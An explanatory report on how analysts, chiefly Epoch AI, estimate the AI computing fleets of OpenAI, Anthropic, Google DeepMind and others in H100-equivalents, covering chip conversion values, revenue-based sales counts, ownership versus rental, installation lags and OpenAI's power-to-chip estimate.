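# How many AI chips the leading AI developers have: estimates in H100-equivalents

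## The unit of count and what counts as a developer's chips

Companies that build large AI models train and run them on accelerators, processors designed for the arithmetic these models need. Nvidia, whose accelerators are called GPUs, sells the most. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. A leading developer now has access to hundreds of thousands of accelerators, in some cases millions. Because these fleets mix chips of very different speeds, analysts usually express their size as the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would have the same total speed. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, published a large set of such estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026). It covers the five developers that the group believes had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,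 Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which was xAI until SpaceX acquired it.

People count these fleets because computing power limits how large a model a developer can train and how many experiments and customers it can handle at once. Forecasters of AI progress and officials deciding which chips China may buy want the numbers. The world total also limits how many AI agents can run at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models.

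Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and chip makers publish revenue far more regularly than unit sales. Nvidia's filings show how much of its revenue came from its largest customers but not who they are, and some of them resell the chips, as Epoch AI pointed out in a 2024 estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. Google and Meta own theirs but share it between AI research, advertising and many other uses. Analysts therefore have to estimate chip counts from evidence such as disclosed power figures, leaked cloud bills and satellite photographs of data center campuses.

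### The H100-equivalent

One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the peak arithmetic speed of one H100. To convert a fleet, multiply the number of chips of each type by the peak speed of one such chip, add up the results, and divide by the speed of an H100:

H100e = Σ (number of chips × peak 8-bit speed per chip) ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s

The sum covers each type of chip in the fleet. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion arithmetic operations a second, and "8-bit" is the length of the numbers in the calculation. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can usually process more of them a second. The formula uses "dense" speeds. Makers often advertise a figure twice as high, which holds only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. Using that figure in the formula wrongly doubles the estimated size of the fleet.

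The conversion values below follow from specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and its notes on its chip sales data.

| Chip | Designer | Peak 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s or equivalent) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 624 | 0.32 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| H20 | Nvidia, for China | 296 | 0.15 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | Nvidia | about 5,000 | 2.53 |
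| Trainium2 | Amazon | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| TPUv7 | Google | about 4,600 | 2.3 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 1,500–1,600 (assumed) | 0.76–0.81 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 512 | 0.26 |

Some of these values are more certain than others. The H20 figure is derived from total processing performance, a measure used in US export controls that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Dividing the H20's 2,368 by 8 bits gives 296. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no published 8-bit speed, so Epoch AI assumes it is about twice the 16-bit speed, which its sources list as 780 to 800 teraFLOP/s. Public specifications for Cambricon's Siyuan 590, another Chinese chip, are few and inconsistent.

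Google's average H100e per chip is also changing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments by Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, at roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, totaling 2 million H100e. That is about 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than a TPUv7, which suggests that some of those chips were faster than a TPUv7, unless the difference is due to rounding.

The word "chip" can refer to different units. Each GPU in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was counting the pieces when he spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025, so Epoch AI halves his figure to 3 million. Nvidia also sells a "superchip" with two complete GPUs on it. The value of 2.53 is for one GPU, so applying it to a count of pieces would give twice the true computing power, and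 applying it to a count of superchips would give half.

Take an invented fleet of 100,000 H100s, 100,000 GB200s and 700,000 Trainium2s:

- 100,000 H100s × 1.00 = 100,000 H100e
- 100,000 GB200s × 2.53 = 253,000 H100e
- 700,000 Trainium2s × 0.656 = about 459,000 H100e

The total is about 812,000 H100e, from 900,000 physical chips. The GB200s are 11% of the chips but provide 31% of the computing power, while the Trainium2s are 78% of the chips and provide 57%. Replacing 100,000 of the Trainium2s with GB200s would add 187,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of the total, without changing the number of chips. A count of physical chips is therefore a poor measure of the computing power of a fleet bought over several years.

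### Eight bits or sixteen

In its 2024 estimates, Epoch AI compared chips by their 16-bit speed, which is 989 teraFLOP/s for the H100. Its current data uses 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the group switched because it believes 8-bit numbers are now widely used for inference (running a trained model to answer users or do work) and for training at the major developers.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit speed doesn't change the count for most chips, because chips such as the A100 and GB200 double their speed at 8-bit, just as the H100 does. Chips that gain less than that count for less under the new measure. Google's TPU v4, from 2022, runs at 275 trillion operations a second in both 16-bit and 8-bit, so it falls from 0.28 of an H100 to 0.14. The count also halves for a chip with no 8-bit mode, because Epoch uses its 16-bit speed in the formula instead. The Siyuan 590 falls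 by less, from 0.35 of an H100 based on its reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations a second to 0.26 based on its reported 8-bit speed, though part of that drop may come from disagreement between the sources for that chip.

Using even shorter numbers would make a bigger difference. The B200, a version of the Blackwell GPU sold outside the GB200 system, reaches 9,000 teraFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so for work that tolerates 4-bit numbers, a B200 does the peak arithmetic of about 4.5 H100s, compared with about 2.3 when both chips use 8-bit numbers.

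### Peak speed and useful speed

All these values describe theoretical arithmetic speed. In practice, a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or results from other chips, so its actual performance can differ greatly from its theoretical speed. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under American export limits on arithmetic speed, so it does arithmetic about a seventh as fast as an H100. But its memory is faster and larger. It can read about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for an H100, and holds 96 gigabytes, compared with 80.

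Inference speed can depend on how fast a chip reads memory rather than how fast it does arithmetic. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in 8 bits, for a total of 70 gigabytes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to read the model 48 times, so a single user receives at most 48 tokens a second, although the chip's arithmetic would be enough for about 14,000. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it can read the model 57 times a second, which makes it about a fifth faster than the H100 for a single user.

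Operators group requests from many users because the chip is too expensive to run for one. Each pass through the model then produces a token for every user in the group, and arithmetic speed matters more as the group grows. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic ceiling of about 2,100 tokens a second with 37 users. The H100 matches that rate at 44 users, and its output can keep rising until it has nearly 300. For short exchanges with large groups, the H100 therefore produces far more tokens a second.

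Long conversations, by contrast, favor the H20. The chip must keep a record of each user's conversation in memory (engineers call it the KV cache) and read it again for every token, and users can't share that record as they share the model. With a 70-gigabyte model loaded, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for all its users' records and the H20 has 26. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations strain the fast memory on the chip and force operators to move some of this data to slower memory. The H100 may then never serve large enough groups of users at once to benefit from its faster arithmetic.

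Training, by contrast, is usually limited by arithmetic speed, so Epoch AI describes its conversions as approximate and most accurate for training. An H20 is probably worth close to its 0.15 H100e for that work. Analysts put Nvidia's 2024 H20 shipments at about a million, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. Those chips count as 150,000 H100e, but they would count as 1.2 million if converted by memory bandwidth.

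More conventional chips have the same problem to a lesser degree. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it contains the same logic die, as the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes in its work on chip exports. But the H200 is better at inference because it has six stacks of newer memory, while the H100 has five older ones. Its bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes a second, 43% more than the H100's. The H100e count does not reflect these advantages.

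H100-equivalents also leave out networking. A large model has to be split over many chips, which constantly exchange results. Nvidia sells most of its GB200s, and the later GB300s, in racks that link 72 GPUs closely together. A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis is meant to capture the effect. It replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt, within set limits on speed and delay. Forkast, a news site, reports that a GB300 rack served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, roughly 20 times as many as the H200. On Epoch AI's figures for speed and power, a megawatt of GB200s has only about 1.8 times the H100e of a megawatt of H200s, and the GB300 does no better on that measure. The benchmark covers one kind of work at one speed target, and a different target would give a different ratio, but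 the choice of test alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.8 and 20.

Two chips with equal peak speeds can deliver quite different amounts of work if engineers have spent ten years tuning software for one and two years for the other. Less mature software has been a disadvantage for Amazon's chips, but Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) write in *AWS Challenger* that software for Trainium used to be an enormous challenge and no longer is. They replayed coding-agent sessions on Trainium3, the successor to Trainium2, and found that it delivered more performance per dollar of total cost than any other accelerator in the comparison except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. This result doesn't convert into H100e because it measures performance per dollar, but it does show that a chip's useful output can rise over time as its software improves, with no change to the hardware.

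Li (2026), also of Epoch, sets out an alternative measure in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, an index that combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applies the index to chip sales and reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The H100e therefore understates the growth in how much work AI agents can do.

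The H100-equivalent is worth keeping partly because it is easy to picture. A million H100s means something to people who have no feeling for 2 × 10²¹ operations a second. Epoch AI calls the unit "an imperfect proxy" but also considers operations per second the most useful measure of a chip, since performing operations is what the chip is for. I think a sceptical reader would find the practical argument for the unit stronger.

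An exchange rate based on measured performance depends on the model, the number of users, the required response speed and the software version, so it changes with each new test. The H100e needs only one specification per chip, which nearly every maker publishes. The chip counts are themselves rough. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, and for training on mainstream chips, the unit probably adds little to that error. The unit is least reliable for comparing how many users unlike fleets could serve, such as a Chinese fleet full of H20s and an American one full of GB200s.

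### Whose chips, and which of them

When a headline says how many chips a company "has", it can mean several things, and the differences between them are larger than most of the errors above. The clearest case is Google, which owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. About 3.4 million of that was running, and Google DeepMind, its AI lab, had the use of about 1.6 million. Any of these figures could fairly be reported as the number of chips Google has, depending on the question, though the largest is about three times the smallest.

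Developers can use chips they don't own by renting them. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a ranking by ownership almost entirely leaves out two of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* therefore warns that it "tracks ownership, not usage". Ownership and usage figures also can't be added together, because that would count rented chips twice. For example, the chips Anthropic rents from Google belong in both Google's ownership total and Anthropic's usage total.

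Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models to their own cloud customers, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. It's debatable whether the chips behind these services should count as the developer's, since the developer may earn money from them without being able to switch them to research. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting. It counts the computing power used to serve Claude as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. It doesn't try to add the computing power Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not pay for it. This choice may change the estimates for the two developers by 10 to 25%.

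Chips take months to install, so more have been sold than are running. Epoch AI's sales data is meant to count chips that a maker has delivered and that are ready to install, whether or not they are switched on. Fleets are growing so fast that, on the central estimate, nearly a third of what Google owned at the end of 2025 was not yet in operation. Company statements often don't make clear whether chips are running. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed" of Trainium2, and Epoch AI had to consider whether "landed" meant delivered or operational. The sales totals also include chips that owners have since retired, but this error is likely small because most chips are only a year or two old.

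The last distinction, between a parent company and its AI lab, matters most for Google and Meta. Google devotes about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business, which includes renting chips to outside firms, and part of the rest to search, advertising and other products. Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Counting every Google or Meta chip toward building better models would therefore overstate both companies relative to OpenAI, which uses nearly all its chips for its own models. But the line is hard to draw even with full access to the accounts. DeepMind's research may also improve Google's advertising systems, and a model that generates video might or might not count as frontier AI. Epoch AI includes the computing these labs use for research and for serving their models to users, and tries to leave out the core advertising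 business, but acknowledges that it has not fully settled the boundary between the two.

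## The worldwide count from chip sales

Epoch AI estimates the world total mainly from the revenue that chip makers report every quarter. The large data centers it tracks held only a minority of the world's AI computing power in early 2026, according to its *FAQ* on chip ownership, so counting chips at those sites, though more direct, would have missed most of the total. The estimates for individual developers also depend on the sales count. Google's and Meta's fleets are estimated as shares of it, and converting OpenAI's electrical power into a number of chips requires knowing which chips Nvidia was selling at the time.

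### From revenue to chips

Nvidia has sold most of the world's AI computing power, so its sales matter most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data sets out a calculation that repeats for every quarter since early 2022:

1. Take Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware.
2. Split that revenue among the types of chip on sale.
3. Divide each part by the average price of that chip to get the number sold.
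4. Multiply each number by the chip's H100e value and add up the results.

The revenue figures are the most reliable input. Nvidia splits its reported data center revenue into "compute" and networking equipment, such as switches and cables. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. It was $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch leaves out networking and assumes that 95 to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

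Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, but its executives give many details when they present results. In the quarter ending January 2025, the first with large Blackwell sales, Blackwell brought in $11 billion, about a third of the total. The next quarter, its share was nearly 70%.

Prices are harder to estimate because press reports and analysts disagree. SemiAnalysis puts a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs at $3.2 to $3.5 million, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million. That works out to $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, including some networking, which Nvidia books separately. Epoch used a range of $33,000 to $42,000.

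Dividing $11 billion by $37,000, near the middle of that range, gives about 300,000 chips for the first Blackwell quarter. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so roughly two-thirds of these chips, or 200,000, belong to the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's full model gives 201,198 for that quarter. At 2.53 H100e each, they add about 509,000 H100e to the world total. A price at the bottom of the range would mean 12% more chips, and a price at the top would mean 12% fewer.

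Epoch's estimates can be checked against Nvidia's own figures. Jensen Huang said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch used Huang's figure to set its prices. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data, fixing a bug pushed the Hopper count above Huang's, and the group then raised its assumed prices. The Blackwell count is about 15% below Huang's. Epoch may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the model assumes. If Huang's numbers are right and the missing chips were GB200s, the model undercounts Blackwells by about 1.2 million H100e and overcounts Hoppers by 0.3 million, a net error of about 5% of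 what all makers had sold by then.

The method differs for other makers. Epoch estimates Google's TPU count from Broadcom's revenue and an estimated cost per chip. AMD reports its revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together, but it disclosed that the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Amazon uses its Trainium chips in its own data centers instead of selling them, so Epoch relies on the company's statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2s. For Huawei, Epoch combines other analysts' counts.

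### The total

By the end of 2025, these makers had sold about 20 million H100e, including over 13 million from Nvidia. The total roughly tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so about two-thirds of it was added that year.

The total leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own accelerators, Intel's Gaudi line, and more specialized hardware from startups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these together probably amount to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta, for example, said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. The total also excludes gaming GPUs, although some people use them for AI.

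Epoch's first published total was lower, at 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported it when it was released in January, when Nvidia's latest results ran only to October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips in that first count would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full power, not counting servers and cooling. That is about twice the average power consumption of New York City.

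Since then, the group has added newer sales and revised older ones. Later that month, it raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, mainly because it now believes that Google switches to new TPU generations faster. In March, in response to Amazon's statement, it cut its Trainium2 count from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which removed about 0.7 million H100e. Separately, the ownership data mistakenly counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice until April, which inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for that dataset.

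In the last quarter of 2025, the five largest makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments by maker, shows 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. Sales have kept rising since. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that TPU shipments doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. That is nearly half of what all five makers shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

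Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales followed that trend after 2025, makers sold about 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the world total to roughly 42 million by the end of September. Actual sales may have fallen short of this extrapolation during the transition between chip generations. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

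### Who bought the chips

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums are easy to assign to an owner, because through 2025 both companies kept the chips they designed. Nvidia's customers are harder to identify, because many buy through server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro.

Nvidia reports the share of its data center revenue that comes from its largest customers as a group. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data, cloud companies accounted for about 45% in the quarter ending July 2024, and large cloud companies for about 50% in several later quarters up to July 2025. Epoch takes the large cloud companies to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia reported "slightly over 50%" for a group of five that also included Meta. Since the percentage barely changed with Meta added, the share of the original four must have fallen.

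To divide the revenue among companies, Epoch starts from two outside estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many Hopper GPUs each company bought in 2024.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg, January 2025) | Hopper GPUs bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of data center revenue to 2024 (Epoch AI) | Share in 2025 (Epoch AI) |
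|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | not estimated | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Microsoft's purchases in 2024 show how a revenue share becomes a number of chips. Microsoft accounted for 19% of all Nvidia's revenue, which includes gaming products that Microsoft presumably doesn't buy. The data center division brought in about 88% of revenue that year, so Microsoft's share of that division's revenue was 19 ÷ 0.88, or about 21.6%. Epoch's figure is 21%. Nvidia sold about 2.67 million H100s and H200s in 2024, so a 21% share gives Microsoft about 561,000.

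Microsoft probably paid less per chip than smaller customers, so its money bought more of them. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest cloud companies pay 5 to 10% less for servers. If buyers with half the market get a discount *d*, the number of chips they receive per dollar, compared with what the average price would imply, is:

(1 − 0.5*d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

This is about 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount, which raises Microsoft's purchases to between 580,000 and 595,000 Hoppers. Microsoft's share of the first Blackwells adds about 44,000 chips, or 110,000 H100e, assuming Microsoft bought the same mix as other customers outside China. In total, Microsoft bought about 700,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in 2024.

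Omdia's count of 485,000 Hoppers is about a sixth lower than this result. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Omdia made its estimate in late 2024 and may not have covered the full year. But Epoch has only these two outside estimates for most of the companies, and neither firm has published enough about its method to show which estimate is more accurate.

For 2025, Epoch had to reconcile the 2024 shares with Nvidia's newer statements. In the older estimates, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together accounted for about 37% of data center revenue. If those three and Oracle made up half, Oracle's share would be 13%. Oracle is unlikely to have bought that much, because its capital spending (what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and computers) was about $35 billion, half of Meta's. Epoch therefore gave Oracle 7 to 8% and raised Amazon's and Google's shares a little.

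Oracle's share also fits what is known about its largest project of that year, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. A 7 to 8% share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and the campus had about 250,000 installed by September. About half of Oracle's new chips would therefore have gone to its biggest customer, which is plausible.

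Capital spending provides a check on Microsoft too. Nvidia's data center revenue was roughly $200 billion in 2025, so a 21% share would have cost Microsoft about $42 billion. That is 38% of its capital spending of about $110 billion, up from around 30% in 2024, as one would expect if the company was shifting its spending toward AI. When Epoch AI instead started from Microsoft's capital spending and estimated how much of it went to Nvidia, it got about 18% of Nvidia's data center revenue. The check is precise enough to rule out a share of 10% or 35%, but not to choose between 18% and 21%. It also showed that the old figure for Meta's share was probably too low for 2025. It is much less useful for Google and Amazon, because both spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon also builds warehouses.

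Epoch doesn't need such a revenue share for CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, because CoreWeave publishes so much about its fleet. CoreWeave had 250,000 GPUs drawing 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts of computing capacity a year later. Epoch converts the added power into chips and estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, the GPUs in service would have earned $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. For xAI, Epoch counts the chips at the company's data centers.

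Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These companies are called hyperscalers because their data centers are so large. They owned about 60% of the computing power of Nvidia's chips, or around 8 million H100e. Google's TPUs added almost 4 million and Amazon's Trainium2s about 0.9 million. AMD's chips, which Epoch assigns mostly to Meta and Microsoft, probably account for most of their remaining million or so.

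Smaller cloud companies and national computing projects outside the US have much of the rest. Governments promote these projects to build up computing power in their own countries, but companies usually own the chips. Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world total through official channels, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear

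The ownership data lists rented chips under the cloud company that provides them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, so nearly all their computing power is listed under those companies. For example, OpenAI would have used some of the 700,000 H100e that Microsoft bought in 2024.

OpenAI appears to have no stake in the Abilene campus, which was built around its needs. Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing hardware there, and the companies Crusoe and Blue Owl own or partly own the site. By contrast, xAI owned most of the chips it used before SpaceX acquired it, the only large independent AI developer to do so.

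Anthropic may also soon become a significant owner. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 TPUv7s. That could be 10 to 20% of the year's TPU production.

Epoch AI's data also simplifies ownership. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of xAI's data centers near Memphis, but Epoch assigns all of it to xAI. Companies also use data centers as collateral for loans. Epoch therefore advises against using its figures to value a company's assets.

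### Sold but not yet running

The sales count includes a chip once its maker books the revenue, which happens on delivery to the first customer. If that customer is a server manufacturer, it still has to build the chip into a server and ship the server to a cloud company. The cloud company then has to install the server in a data center with enough power. The count excludes Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

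There is little direct evidence on how long this takes. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware had a "~3 month installation time" between delivery and earning money. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, it reported deploying more than 50,000 Blackwell GPUs within weeks of getting access to the data center infrastructure they needed. Epoch AI therefore assumes that CoreWeave's typical lag was one quarter in the first half of 2025 and fell to about five weeks by the last quarter. By then, CoreWeave was adding so much capacity that buying chips a quarter early would have left billions of dollars of hardware idle.

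The improvement may be smaller than it sounds. CoreWeave counted the three months from hardware delivery but the "weeks" from access to the infrastructure, and some chips could have been in storage before that. Neither figure includes the time a server manufacturer needs after Nvidia books the sale. CoreWeave may also install chips faster than average, since renting out AI hardware is almost its whole business.

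Delays can also affect the whole industry at once. In early 2025, many GB200 racks had heating problems that reportedly delayed their deployment for months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. Epoch AI points out that an unusually low share of sold chips was therefore running in the first half of that year. It knows of no comparable problem with the GB300.

The lag has a large effect on the total because sales are growing fast. If chips take one quarter to go into service, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e rather than 20 million. If they take two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e, which was between 20 and 30% of the computing power running worldwide, depending on the lag.

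Using a single lag for every chip tends to underestimate how many are running. When sales are growing quickly, the chips that start early add more to the count than the late ones take away. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work immediately. If the total sold has tripled in a year to 20 million H100e, it was 6.7 million a year ago. A third of the 20 million and two-thirds of the 6.7 million would be running, or 11.1 million in all. Applying the typical lag of one year to every chip gives only 6.7 million, and applying the average lag of eight months gives 9.6 million.

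Applying the same lag to every chip can also count a delay twice. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s may already have been running when the company announced the figure, and the counts for Huawei may also describe chips in service. If so, subtracting a quarter's sales for these chips would make the estimate of how many chips are running too low.

Retired chips remain in the sales count, but they matter much less than the lag. The sales data lists only about 1.6 million H100e for 2022 and 2023 combined. Even if owners had scrapped all of those chips, the total at the end of 2025 would fall by just 8%. Many of them are probably still in use, since AI chips generally last several years.

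## OpenAI's fleet, estimated from electrical power

OpenAI has disclosed the size of its fleet at three dates, in gigawatts of electricity rather than chips. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), reported 0.2 GW of computing capacity for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. She used the figures to argue that the company's revenue grows with its computing power. An OpenAI chart labels them as year-end capacity and marks the 2025 figure as an estimate. OpenAI also gave the 1.9 GW figure in an April 2026 memo to investors, according to Quartz (2026).

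OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the earlier, smaller ones are less precise in percentage terms. A reported 0.2 GW could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, a difference of up to 25%, while rounding changes 1.9 GW by less than 3%. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart to check whether they were more exact than the labels, but their heights match the rounded numbers.

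### IT power or facility power

A data center's IT power is the electricity that its computing equipment can draw, including servers, storage and network switches. Facility power also covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio between the two is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

A site with a PUE of 1.4 needs 1.4 watts from its power supply for every watt its computers use. One example is a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, part of Stargate, the $500 billion data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer reports 1.4 GW of IT power there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that the whole site will need about 2 GW, because Texas summers are hot and the site's closed-loop cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling would.

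Friar doesn't say which kind of power OpenAI's figures describe. If 1.9 GW is IT power, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it is facility power, part of it ran the cooling, and Epoch AI says the estimate falls to just over 1 million. The PUE would have to be about 1.7 to get a result that low from Epoch's numbers, which is the top of the range Epoch considers plausible. A PUE of 1.4, as in Shackelford County, would give about 1.2 million.

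Epoch assigns a 90% probability that the figure refers to IT power, partly because technology companies quote IT power more often and partly because the alternative gives a surprisingly small fleet. Neither reason is conclusive. Companies have reported the capacity of the Stargate sites both ways, as IT power and as facility power, and the second reason depends on a prior expectation of the fleet's size. A probability somewhat below 90% would also be reasonable, although OpenAI's cloud bills and a statement by its chief executive, both discussed below, support the IT interpretation.

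### From megawatts to chips

To convert power into chips, Epoch starts with the power draw of the most common Nvidia servers. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU, including the server's CPUs, memory and fans. A rack of 72 GB200s draws about 132 kilowatts, or 1,833 watts per GPU. Epoch multiplies these per-GPU figures by 1.14 to allow for other IT equipment, such as network switches. Dividing a megawatt by the result gives the number of GPUs it can run, and multiplying that number by the H100e value of each GPU gives the computing power per megawatt.

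| Chip | Server power per GPU | With other IT equipment | GPUs per megawatt | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 W | 926 W | 1,080 | 340 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 W | 1,454 W | 688 | 688 |
| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 479 | 1,211 |
| GB300 | 1,944 W | 2,216 W | 451 | 1,142 |

Data from real sites supports these values. Each building at Stargate's Abilene campus has 50,000 Blackwell GPUs and 103 MW of IT power, or 2,060 watts per GPU, compared with 2,090 for the GB200 in the table. CoreWeave's 250,000 GPUs drew 360 MW at the end of 2024, when Hopper was still the main generation, or 1,440 watts each. The Abilene comparison isn't fully independent, since Epoch took the factor of 1.14 from its own data center research, which covers that campus.

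A megawatt of GB200s provides about 1.8 times the computing power of a megawatt of H100s, so the estimate depends on which chips OpenAI was using. OpenAI hasn't published this, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had sold outside China a few months earlier. It also assumes that OpenAI kept its older chips, because the company reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, which SemiAnalysis says typically last five years.

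The calculation below uses rounded shares, chosen to come close to Epoch's results:

| Period | Power added | Chips, by share of that power | H100e per megawatt | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end-2023 | 200 MW | half A100, half Hopper | 514 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 400 MW | all Hopper | 688 | 275,000 |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | one-third Hopper, two-thirds Blackwell | 1,037 | 1,348,000 |

These add up to 1.73 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of 103,000 H100e for the end of 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and 1,743,000 for 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, faster than the 9.5-fold growth in its electrical capacity, because the newer chips do more computation per watt.

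If OpenAI received Blackwells earlier than Nvidia's average customer, these estimates are too low. The total would be about 1.95 million if all the power OpenAI added in 2025 went to GB200s, and about 1.6 million if only half did.

### How wide the range is

Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, and about 276,000 to 485,000 at the end of 2024. To get these ranges, Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for each uncertain input, then drops the lowest and highest 5% of results (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

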